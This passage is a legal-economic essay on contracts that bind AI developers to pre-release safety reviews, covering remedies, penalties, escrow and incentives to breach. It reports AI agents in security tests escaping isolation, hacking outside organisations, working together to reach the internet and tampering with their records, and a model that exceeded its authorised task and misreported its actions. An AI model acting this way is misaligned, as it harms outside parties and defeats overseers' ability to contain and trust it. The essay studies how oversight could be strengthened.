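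Unlike Hugging Face, the developers had a contractor they could bind in advance. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reported that Meta learned of its breach from Irregular. A developer's contract could have required Irregular to check the isolation before each test, stop at the first sign that the test had reached a real system, and notify the developer within 24 hours. Irregular's actual contracts are not public. The date it first noticed the problem is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell how much time such a deadline would have saved.

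Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", while OpenAI and Anthropic described a misunderstanding with the firm. To avoid a dispute over who was at fault, the contract could require a named person at the contractor and another at D to approve the network settings before the test begins. D would still be responsible to P for the contractor's failures, much as Crescent is responsible to Kelun for its subcontractors. If the contractor's knowledge counts as D's, D can't extend the deadline by hiring a contractor that is slow to report an incident.

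The organisations whose systems the models entered were in the weakest position, since they had apparently not agreed to any test. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any of those organisations were considering legal action, and none of the four companies answered. Google said it had made sure the three companies its model affected were told, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*.

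Irregular also declined to tell Martin whether it had other affected clients. It may owe each client confidentiality, so a developer's contract should let the contractor warn other clients about a shared fault without naming anyone.

Developers can also warn each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. The agreement looks well suited to a fault at a supplier they shared, but none of the four has said publicly that it used the agreement in this case. The forum's public description gives no deadline for sharing and no penalty for failing to share, so the agreement is a much weaker tool than a pharmacovigilance agreement.

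### Who stops the model, and who keeps the records?

The person on duty when an alert arrives should have the power to stop a test without asking anyone. A needless delay may compromise an outsider's private data, which is worse than D losing some hours of computing to a needless stop. The clause could require D to cut the model's network access within an hour of a credible alert and suspend the model within 24 hours if D can't explain what happened. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, but did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July.

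P may also have to act if it already distributes a model involved in an incident, and it would need to know whether its customers' version had the same problem. One of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is now sold by OpenAI. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged many of the agents' actions, and P should be able to ask for the evidence behind such a claim.

Both companies should preserve their records from the first alert and suspend automatic deletion. D needs a copy that its models can't reach, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their records. The records may also matter in court. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

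Comparing records can solve a case quickly. On 20 July OpenAI gave Hugging Face a list of credentials it had found, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. Hugging Face had also seen traces of an OpenAI system. Neither company could have been sure from its own evidence alone.

P should also help decide which period the investigators cover. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the June alert and the decision to let the test continue. D and P could jointly appoint one investigator and agree that either party can extend the period back to the first warning sign.

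### Who may tell the public?

An official at Services Australia planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". This would have given the agency time to secure its systems, but it would also have let each party veto the other's announcements about the breach. OpenAI's stated targets at the time were to publish incidents within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

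In the Irregular cases, each developer announced its own incidents. Anthropic did so first, on 30 July. Google decided that its incidents did not require a public statement and confirmed them only in mid-September. For weeks the public heard about what seemed to be separate failures by different models, although one supplier's mistake explained most of what had happened.

D and P could avoid both problems with a short waiting period:

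> Either party may announce an incident 72 hours after notifying the other. The notified party may ask the other to wait up to 14 more days before publishing details that would help an attacker, but may not block the announcement that an incident occurred. This clause does not limit warnings to affected organisations or reports to authorities.

### When can testing start again?

After finding that its agents had taken over an internal system, OpenAI repaired the system and resumed its security tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI's staff had fixed the flaws they knew about but had not realized that the agents were working together.

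OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can approve a restart, but that person will apparently be inside the company. It is also unclear whether the SSC heard about the earlier failures, as Not For Private Gain points out. D and P could involve an outsider:

> D will not restart the affected test, or give the same model similar access, until D has explained the cause in writing, someone who did not design the repair has tested it, and P's safety officer has agreed. If P has not answered within five business days, the expert decides.

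P might have approved the 7 July restart too, since the repair looked sound. But D would have had to explain in writing how and why its agents took control of the system, and OpenAI's leaders did not yet know why.

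## What remedies follow if the developer releases early?

Suppose on day 28 of the 65-day review, P learns that D will start selling the model on day 35. D will have finished its tests by then, but nobody will have approved the release. P has a week to stop the launch. After that, P will mostly be limited to seeking damages, and it will have trouble proving how much it has lost.

### Can P get an injunction within a week?

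The U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) sets the test in federal courts for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the trial. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm (harm that money can't repair) without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. The test for a permanent injunction is much the same, except that the plaintiff must already have won the case.

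*Winter* was about US Navy exercises that used sonar to find submarines and that environmental groups said would injure whales and dolphins. According to Akin Gump's *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008), the Court required probable harm, not just possible harm. If P argues that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, it is describing only possible harm. P would do better to rely on harm that is almost certain, such as losing the review it bargained for and, with it, the chance to insist on more safeguards.

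The plaintiff can still raise the danger to strangers when the judge considers the public interest, but the developer can reply that hospitals are waiting for the model. In *Winter*, the Court held that the public interest favoured the Navy and would have outweighed even probable harm to the marine mammals.

English courts are more willing to enforce a promise not to do something than a promise to do something. The usual authority is *Doherty v Allman* (1878), in which a landlord tried to stop a tenant from turning old store buildings into houses. Lord Cairns said that when parties knowingly agree that one of them won't do something, a court need only order that party to keep the promise, without weighing convenience or loss. The tenant had made no such promise and won, but later judges have followed the remark. P therefore has a better chance of enforcing "D will not release the model before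 approval" than "D will complete the review", because a judge would have to supervise the review.

Judges are more cautious about granting injunctions before trial, when they don't yet know who is right, but they can act quickly if the breach is obvious. In *Araci v Fallon* (2011), a jockey had promised a racehorse owner that he would not ride a rival horse in the Derby, then agreed to ride one. The trial judge thought damages would be enough, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and barred him from riding it. An order after the race would have been useless, and a party enforcing a safety review contract could argue the same about an order after launch.

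An early order can be expensive for P. An English judge normally makes the applicant promise to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong, and an American federal judge normally requires a bond for the same purpose. If an order cost D $3 million a day in profit for 30 days and D later won the case, P could owe up to $90 million. D and P could agree on a much lower figure in their contract, although a judge might not accept it.

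### How did Vulcan win a four-month halt?

Martin Marietta and Vulcan are the two largest American producers of crushed stone, sand and gravel for construction. They had discussed a merger on and off since the early 2000s. When they resumed talks in 2010, they signed two agreements that limited what each could do with the other's confidential information. Martin was especially worried about secrecy because a European company had recently turned friendly talks with it into a hostile bid. Martin's own lawyer tightened the wording of the main agreement.

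After the talks failed in 2011, Martin attempted the kind of hostile takeover it had feared facing itself. It used Vulcan's information to prepare an offer directly to Vulcan's shareholders and campaigned to replace some of Vulcan's directors. The information had helped Martin raise its estimate of the yearly savings from a merger by as much as $100 million. Martin also published details of the talks without first following the agreed procedure for disclosures.

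Neither of Martin Marietta's agreements with Vulcan contained a standstill on takeover bids. But Delaware's Court of Chancery barred Martin from pursuing its bid for four months because it had broken its promises about confidential information. Davis Polk's *Delaware Court Temporarily Blocks Martin Marietta’s Hostile Bid to Acquire Rival Vulcan* warned other bidders that they could face the same result with or without a standstill.

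On appeal, Martin argued that Vulcan had not proved irreparable harm. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Company* (2012) for two reasons. The main agreement said that money would not be a sufficient remedy and that the injured party was entitled to an injunction, and Delaware courts accept such a clause as proof of irreparable harm. Vulcan had also shown real harm: it had lost negotiating leverage, its employees were worried, and the bid had distracted its executives from their plans for the business.

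The trial judge based the four months on the time between the start of the bid in December 2011 and the expiry of the main agreement in May 2012. In practice, the order delayed Martin by about a year, because Martin missed Vulcan's annual meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this was fair, since Martin had caused the problem. By the same reasoning, a judge could order D to take its model offline for as many days as it had launched early, even if D's customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime.

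A full trial may finish too late to help P, though. IndiaCorpLaw describes a case that ran from December to the end of May even though the courts hurried. D and P's review would have ended months earlier, so P needs a preliminary order, and an irreparable-harm clause helps less with that than it would at trial. Morris James (2016) cites other Delaware cases in which the clause counts as an admission but isn't enough on its own to justify a preliminary injunction. *Contracting For Irreparable Harm May Not Be As Effective As You Think* (vLex) reports that federal courts also differ from Delaware's on what the applicant has to prove.

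P should still ask for the clause, but it should spell out the harm, and it should come with a duty to give notice:

> D will tell P the date of any planned release at least 14 days in advance. D accepts that a release before approval would deprive P of the review and of its chance to require further safeguards, and that money could not replace either. P may seek an order to prevent or reverse the release as well as any sum fixed in this contract.

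Without the first sentence, P might read about the launch in the news. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, recommends audit rights for a similar reason. It points out that security failures are hard to detect and prove, so a claim after the event is often inadequate.

### Would an emergency arbitrator be quicker?

If the contract sends disputes to arbitration, P may be able to ask an arbitration institution to appoint an emergency arbitrator before the main arbitrators are in place. The International Chamber of Commerce normally appoints one within two days. The arbitrator then has up to 15 days to decide, so a ruling in P's favor could come ten days after the launch. P would therefore have to ask for a temporary hold at the outset.

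An emergency arbitrator also can't punish D for disobeying an order. P would need a court to enforce the order, which would not bind a cloud supplier that never agreed to the arbitration.

In *Gerald Metals v Timis* (2016), an English judge held that the court should not step in if an emergency arbitrator could act effectively in time. The developer could cite this case to ask a court to refuse the other party's request, even though their contract lets that party choose between a court and an arbitrator. The other party would have to show that an arbitrator would probably be too slow, which is easier four days before a launch than four weeks before.

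### What can a court do after the release?

If the developer runs the model on its own servers, a judge can order the developer to switch it off. This would stop new use, but it would not take back attack instructions that someone obtained from the model on the first day. A rival might also have collected enough of the model's answers to train its own model.

If D has published the model's weights, an order would achieve very little. D could delete the files from its website, but thousands of strangers might have copies by then. The order would bind D and anyone who knowingly helped D defy it, but it would not require a student who had already downloaded the model to delete it, and P would have no contract with the student to rely on.

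English judges faced a similar problem with *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoirs. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to keep stopping British newspapers from reporting its contents, because the book was already on sale around the world. A judge could still forbid D to publish updates or sell support for the model, but copies already released would keep working without them.

### What has P lost?

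If D launched on its own website on day 35 and took customers who would have bought through P on day 65, P could claim damages for the lost profit and for the cost of any work the early launch wasted. But if P also sold the model from day 35, P may have made money from D's breach.

The loss that the review was supposed to prevent is harder to claim. Suppose the early release created an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost strangers $50 billion. The average cost is $50 million, but P can't recover that from D. P loses nothing unless the accident happens, and even then the $50 billion loss falls on the victims, and any claim for it is theirs. P could recover only its own losses from the accident, such as lost customers, legal fees and any compensation it had to pay.

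English law lets one party to a contract recover a loss that somebody else suffered only in narrow exceptions, which mostly concern goods in transit and defective buildings. If a court found a breach but no loss to P, it would award a token sum.

### Is $4 million a day a penalty?

D and P could avoid this problem by fixing the damages in advance:

> D will pay P $4 million for each day on which D makes a Covered Model available to the public before approval.

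If D launched on day 35 and the expert approved the model on day 65, D would owe $120 million. P would not have to prove any loss, but D could argue that the sum was a penalty. English and US courts refuse to enforce penalties, though they define them differently.

Under English law, as set out by the UK Supreme Court in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), a fixed sum for a breach is a penalty if it is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest the innocent party has in the promise being kept. Mr Makdessi had sold a large stake in his Middle Eastern advertising group, in a deal worth up to $147.5 million, and had promised not to compete with it. If he did, he would lose the later instalments of the price and could have to sell his remaining shares cheaply. He argued that he would lose far more than the buyer could. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2015) reports that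 the court upheld the terms because the buyer had an interest in protecting the goodwill it had paid for.

P could argue that it has a similar interest in its reputation as a careful distributor. It might also rely on the benefit to other people. In the same judgment, the court upheld an £85 charge for staying too long in a shopping centre car park. Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi* explains that the charge protected the parking company's income and also the efficient use of the car park, which helped the shops and their customers. But the company managed the car park under a contract with the site's owner, whereas P has no contract with the public it would be protecting. P's argument would be stronger if the contract said that one purpose of the review was to protect the public.

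When well-advised parties with similar bargaining power negotiate a contract, the UK Supreme Court starts from a strong presumption that they are the best judges of what remedy for breach is legitimate. It also approved a 1904 decision that let a shipbuilder's customer charge £500 for each week of delay. An English court would therefore probably enforce a charge of $4 million a day for the first month.

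The payments could become a problem over a longer period. If the expert refused approval after D had already published the weights, the model would remain available permanently, and the payments would total $1.46 billion after a year. D and P should stop the payments after a fixed number of days, perhaps 60.

Under section 1671(b) of California's Civil Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a fixed sum in a commercial contract is valid unless the challenger shows that it was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. But California's judges ask how the sum relates to the loss the parties could have expected, and P gets much less help from its wider interests.

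The California Supreme Court's *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan Assn* (1998) shows how strictly courts can review a fixed sum charged for a breach. A property developer and his wife borrowed $2.3 million for two years. They could repay early without charge after the first six months, but only if they had never been more than 15 days late with a payment. They were late once, and when they sold the property the lender charged them six months' interest on the whole loan, about $113,000. The court accepted that a fixed sum may encourage people to perform, so long as it is also a reasonable attempt to estimate the loss. This charge was not a reasonable estimate of the loss from one late payment, so the lender had to return the money.

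Suppose that when D and P signed, P expected an early release to cost it $1 million a day in lost sales and $500,000 a day in refunds and extra monitoring, or $45 million over 30 days. A claim for $120 million would be more than two and a half times as much, and a California judge could well call it a penalty. P would then get only the loss it could prove, which might be close to nothing, instead of automatically getting $45 million. A rate of $1.5 million a day, with the calculation attached to the contract, would be much safer.

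Many other American courts follow section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It allows a sum that is reasonable in light of either the expected or the actual loss, and of how hard the loss is to prove. A sum of $120 million might therefore survive if the launch cost P $100 million, even though P had expected to lose much less. But the official commentary adds that a large sum is unenforceable if the breach clearly caused no loss. If D's early launch went smoothly and P made money from it, even the rate of $1.5 million a day might fail.

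P can't solve this in California by having D promise not to challenge the sum. Akin Gump's *Parties Cannot Waive California's Prohibition on Unenforceable Penalties* (2014) describes a borrower who had given up his right to object. After he missed a payment, the lender obtained a judgment for $58,829.35, all but $727.50 of it "punitive damages". The trial court still found that the damages had no rational relationship to the lender's loss.

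P could instead call the money a fee:

> D may release a Covered Model before approval if it pays P $4 million a day.

In England the penalty rule applies only to the consequences of a breach, so it doesn't cover a genuine fee. But wording the payment as a fee gives D permission to release early, so P would make the $120 million easier to collect by giving up its right to an injunction. If P kept the ban on early release and only renamed the payment a "fee", a court would look at what the clause did. The lender in *Ridgley* tried something similar, describing its charge as a valid fee that it had offered to waive, and lost.

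### Can P take D's profits?

A court sometimes makes a party that broke a contract hand over its profits, a remedy called disgorgement. The leading English case is *Attorney General v Blake* (2000). George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, had promised in 1944 not to publish official information, but later did so in his memoirs. The government had suffered no financial loss, since the information was no longer secret, but the House of Lords awarded it the roughly £90,000 that the publisher still owed him.

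The judges said that courts should do this only in exceptional cases, when the ordinary remedies are inadequate. Courts would consider whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the profitable activity. P has a fair argument that it did, because the standstill was meant to keep D from selling the model. D would answer that an early launch is an ordinary commercial breach, unlike a spy's treachery.

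Section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* has a clearer American rule. It allows a claim for the profit from a deliberate breach if damages would not adequately protect what the other side was promised. American courts have seldom used it, but the US Supreme Court cited it in *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), after Nebraska had taken more than its share of water from a river. Nebraska had to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's loss and, because it had knowingly run a serious risk of breaking the states' agreement, another $1.8 million from its own gains. A developer that released a model before the review was finished would have knowingly run at least as serious a risk of breaking its contract.

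Even if P persuaded the judge, there might be little profit to collect. P could claim only what D earned by launching early, and D would argue that most of its customers would have bought the model a month later anyway. Some developers spend more on running a popular model than they receive from its users, so D could win a large share of the market and still show a loss for the month. D and P could avoid that problem by agreeing to share revenue from an early release instead of profit, but D would then argue that P's share was a penalty.

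### Would a liability cap undo all this?

Most technology contracts limit what each side can owe. Bridge and colleagues expect AI suppliers to seek to cap some of their largest liabilities at a multiple of the customer's fees. They also warn customers about clauses that make a small credit the "sole and exclusive remedy" for poor service.

Suppose P pays D $20 million a year, and the contract caps D's liability at one year's fees. At $4 million a day, D would reach the cap on the fifth day, and P would lose $100 million of the $120 million it could otherwise recover. The cap might also limit a claim for D's profits. P should therefore seek a separate, higher cap for early release, as Bridge and colleagues suggest for copyright and patent claims.

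Even if the contract makes an exception for "wilful" breaches, a limit on D's liability may still apply to an early release. In *Metropolitan Life v Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier had stopped work on a contract that was losing it money. The contract limited the supplier's liability except for "willful acts", which New York's highest court read to mean acts intended to harm the other side. The supplier had acted deliberately, but for its own financial benefit, so the limit still applied. D would make the same argument if it released early to beat a competitor. The exception should therefore cover "any release before approval, whatever D's reason".

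### What can a partner do without a court?

D's partners may be able to act on the day of the launch without asking a judge:

| Step | Cost to the party that takes it | Does it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company refuses to host the model | Its hosting fees, plus damages if it had no right to refuse | Only if D has no other servers. It does not stop D from publishing the weights |
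| An escrow agent keeps a key that D needs to use the weights outside the test environment | The agent's fees and slower work during testing | Yes, unless D has another usable copy |
| P withdraws a licence to its data or software | Royalties, and probably D's goodwill | Not physically, but D may infringe P's rights by going ahead |
| P or an investor withholds a payment | Possibly a weaker partner, if D needs the money | No, if D can raise money elsewhere |
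| P collects on a bank guarantee | Part of the bank's fee, if D adds it to the price | No |
| P keeps its customers on the old model | Sales to customers who want the new one | Only for P's customers |
| P terminates the contract | All its future income from D's models | No |

Running a model for millions of people takes a great deal of computing power, so D's only cloud supplier could delay the launch for weeks by refusing service. Publishing the weights takes almost no computing power, because D only has to upload a set of files and other people supply the computers to run them.

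In escrow, a neutral agent would hold the model's weights until a stated event. Software companies often leave a copy of their source code with an agent so that customers can get it if the company goes bankrupt. In a release review, the agent would instead keep the weights from their owner. D has to run the model to test it, so D and P would need secure hardware that let D's testers use the weights but not copy them. D may also have saved a nearly equivalent version the day before it handed over the final one. Escrow would work better for a copy that D had given to P, since P has no training run from which to make another.

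P could deposit a $60 million launch payment with an escrow agent, who would pay D only after written approval. If D launched early, it would not have earned the money, so P would not have to prove a loss. The buyer of Mr Makdessi's company similarly paid $31.5 million of the price into escrow, and he and his fellow seller were to receive it in four instalments as they restructured the group. The $60 million should be a real part of the price, because a court could otherwise treat the arrangement as a disguised penalty.

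D might offer to deposit its own money and forfeit it if it released early. English courts can apply the penalty rule to a forfeited deposit. In a 1993 case on a sale of land in Jamaica, the seller had to return a deposit of 25 percent of the price because it could not justify asking for more than the customary 10 percent.

Five hundred years ago, English creditors often used bonds in which someone promised to pay a large sum unless he did a certain task, such as finishing a piece of work. The creditor could demand the whole sum without proving any loss. Judges later limited creditors to their actual loss, and the modern penalty rule grew out of those cases. Section 356 of the Restatement applies the same limit to bonds today.

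A bank guarantee is more useful to P because P would be paid before any dispute was settled. The bank would pay when P presented a signed statement that D had released the model without approval. D could then sue to recover anything above what P was entitled to. If the bank charged 1 percent a year, a $120 million guarantee would cost D $1.2 million a year.

Bridge and colleagues propose that a customer should be able to stay on one version of a model for at least 12 months and to reject a change that is likely to make the service materially worse. P could ask for the right to stay on the old model whenever a new one lacked approval. This would protect P's customers and keep most of P's income, but it would not protect people who bought the new model directly from D.

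**Termination** usually harms P more than D. Bridge and colleagues point out that a refund is poor compensation for a customer that has built its own systems around a model, and P would have the same problem with its product. P might sensibly keep the right to terminate but use it only after a second early release.

Any of these steps can also harm P if it is mistaken about the release. If P withholds $60 million because it thinks D has released the model, but D has only given access to testers the contract allows, P is in breach. D and P could let their expert decide within two days whether a release has happened. The money would stay in escrow until then.

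## When does it pay a developer to breach, renegotiate or refuse?

A developer will probably keep its promise to wait for the review if breaking it would cost more than waiting. Otherwise it could release the model early and pay damages, pay the other party to drop the review, or refuse to agree to a review clause in the first place.

### Is it cheaper to pay than to wait?

Call D's extra profit from an early release G. P has some chance, p, of winning a claim for a sum R, so on average D expects to pay p × R. D may also lose L, the value of its future business with P. Breach pays D if:

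> G > (p × R) + L

Suppose D could earn an extra $300 million by releasing its model on day 35 instead of day 65. The contract fixes damages at $4 million a day, so R is $120 million for the 30 days. D's lawyers think P has only a 60 percent chance of collecting, partly because a court might call the sum a penalty. D's expected payment is therefore $72 million, which leaves a gain of $228 million before subtracting L.

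For damages alone to deter D, R would have to be at least $500 million, or about $16.7 million a day. P could ask for that much, but a judge would be more likely to strike down a sum that large, which would lower p.

A realistic threat of an injunction works much better. If a judge would stop the release four times in five, D has a one in five chance of making its $228 million, so its expected gain falls to $45.6 million. Any L above that deters D, as long as P would end the relationship even over an attempt that a judge had stopped. If P would forgive such an attempt, L would still have to exceed $228 million.

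These figures are invented, but $300 million is not a lot for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. A new model that raised that revenue by 5.5 percent would bring in about $300 million in 30 days. Damages of $120 million would equal about 16 hours of revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed. If the company had spare computing capacity, it could therefore keep much of the extra revenue as profit.

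The formula leaves out legal fees and regulatory fines, which would make breach less attractive. It also leaves out competition, and a rival that was about to launch and had signed no such contract would make breach more attractive. D's executives may have different incentives from its shareholders, since the person who picks the launch date might get a bonus for the launch and leave before the trial. The formula also omits harm to the public, because D doesn't pay for most of it.

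### Would an early release be an "efficient breach"?

Some lawyers and economists think a company should break a contract if it would gain more than the other side would lose, and it pays for that loss. They call this efficient breach. Suppose a factory agrees to sell a machine for $100,000 to a buyer who would make a $20,000 profit from it. A second buyer then offers $150,000. If the factory sells to the second buyer and pays the first $20,000, it is still $30,000 better off, and nobody is worse off.

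Ian Macneil criticised this idea in 1982, pointing out that the factory could have asked the first buyer to release it and shared the extra money, so the case for breach depends on breaking the contract being cheaper than asking. Daniel Friedmann objected in 1989 that the same reasoning would let people take their neighbours' property and pay for it whenever they could make more money from it.

An early release might also harm people other than P. The table combines D's gain of $300 million and P's expected loss of $45 million with the expected cost to strangers of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage. It leaves out what customers gain from having the model a month sooner.

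| Case | D's gain | Part taken from rivals | P's loss | Strangers' average loss | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident | $300m | $0 | $45m | $50m | $205m gain |
| Same chance, but most of D's customers would have used a rival's model | $300m | $250m | $45m | $50m | $45m loss |
| 1 in 100 chance of an accident | $300m | $0 | $45m | $500m | $245m loss |

D expects to make $228 million in every row, so it has no profit motive to find out which row it is in.

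### Why might both companies skip the review?

Every long contract is incomplete, meaning that it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation. When a situation arises that the contract doesn't settle, the parties renegotiate, and whoever controls something the other needs has the advantage. Economists such as Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize in 2016 for work on contracts, have studied this kind of renegotiation.

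Suppose the joint committee finds on day 33 that the model sometimes hides its mistakes, a behavior that none of the tests in Annex A measures. P wants three more weeks to investigate. But P has spent two years building its product around D's models, and D hints that it may offer the next model to another distributor. Economists call this kind of pressure a hold-up. P could also hold up D by stalling the review.

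P may agree to drop the review without any persuading, because it could then start selling on day 35 too. Suppose that would earn P an extra $40 million, and that P's expected share of the losses from a possible accident is $2 million. P would be $38 million better off without the review, even if D paid it nothing. Strangers would still bear an expected loss of $50 million, which neither company has to take into account.

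If P hesitates, D can offer to pay for its consent. If D thinks it could get away with a breach, it will pay no more than the breach would cost, which is $72 million plus L. If the standstill is certain to hold, D would pay up to $300 million. **A stronger standstill therefore makes P's consent more valuable**, but P can collect that value only by consenting.

The two companies could also do this after the release. D releases the model on day 35, P threatens to sue, and they settle privately for about $72 million, leaving the model on sale.

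D and P's contract limits waivers, but the companies could sign another contract that removes those limits. Judge Cardozo said in the 1919 New York case *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration* that parties can change a clause that forbids changes, just as they can change any other clause. To prevent this, D and P would need to give a veto over such changes to someone who earns nothing from the launch, such as a charity or a state.

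### Can future business do the work of a court?

In 1963 the law professor Stewart Macaulay published interviews with businesspeople and lawyers in Wisconsin. He found that companies often settled disputes without suing or even mentioning the contract, because they wanted to keep doing business with each other. Economists now call this kind of agreement a relational contract. It is self-enforcing if each side always expects to gain more by continuing to cooperate than by cheating.

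In the formula, L therefore has the same effect as R. Suppose P brings D $60 million a year more than any other distributor would, and D expects the partnership to last five more years. If D discounts future income by 10 percent a year, L is about $227 million, almost enough on its own to cancel the $228 million gain from breach. If D also faced the four in five chance of an injunction, the extra income from one more year with P, worth about $55 million today, would be enough.

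This protection disappears as the partnership nears its end. If both companies know their contract expires in December and neither plans to renew it, D loses almost nothing from an early release in November. P should therefore avoid an expiry date that falls soon after a planned launch. L also shrinks if D finds an equally good distributor.

If D breaks a promise, it can lose other relationships as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic tries to use its reputation with job applicants. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some applicants name a practice only to show that they would fit in.

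If Amodei is right, a developer known for skipping safety reviews might find it harder to hire. But applicants can react only to what they hear about, so D's reputation would be unharmed if D and P quietly waived the last three tests under a confidential contract.

### Did a launch date shorten GPT-4o's safety tests?

In spring 2024 OpenAI compressed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Three unnamed people told the Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A representative of the testing team said a week was enough, but also said, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some features for more safety work.

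This is good evidence that the launch date determined how much time there was for testing, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result. The staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and the team had agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

D and P could copy the fallback. Suppose D could launch an approved earlier version on day 35 and earn $200 million of the $300 million from it. Releasing the new version early would then earn D only another $100 million, or $28 million after expected damages. A fairly modest L would deter the early release, and D's sales staff would still have something to launch.

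### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Anthropic used to describe its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

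Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had become more interested in economic growth and competitiveness than in AI safety.
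- A single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, points to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They were unhappy with the change at first, but decided that it was better to be honest about the constraints than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

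According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced a pause. D would have the same reason not to declare that a review trigger had been met, and the more a review costs D, the stronger that reason is.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment applies if a less careful competitor is close behind, which is when an early release would be worth most.

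Anthropic's board can change the policy without any outsider's consent. It must first consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, though some changes strengthened outside review. Even if a contract had required a distributor's consent, a distributor in P's position would probably have given it.

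### Why did developers delay on their own in 2026?

Several delays in 2026 suggest that developers don't always put the launch first. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) linked that pause to two incidents in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

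OpenAI paused again in September after a research model in training got limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed previously unknown flaws that they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. A delay can therefore benefit the developer, which makes G smaller than it would seem from lost sales alone.

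These were pauses in training, and a company can pause training for 11 days without changing a launch date. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what a review clause would require. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in tests it sometimes went beyond its authorised task and did not accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra was not the model that had reached the internet in September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

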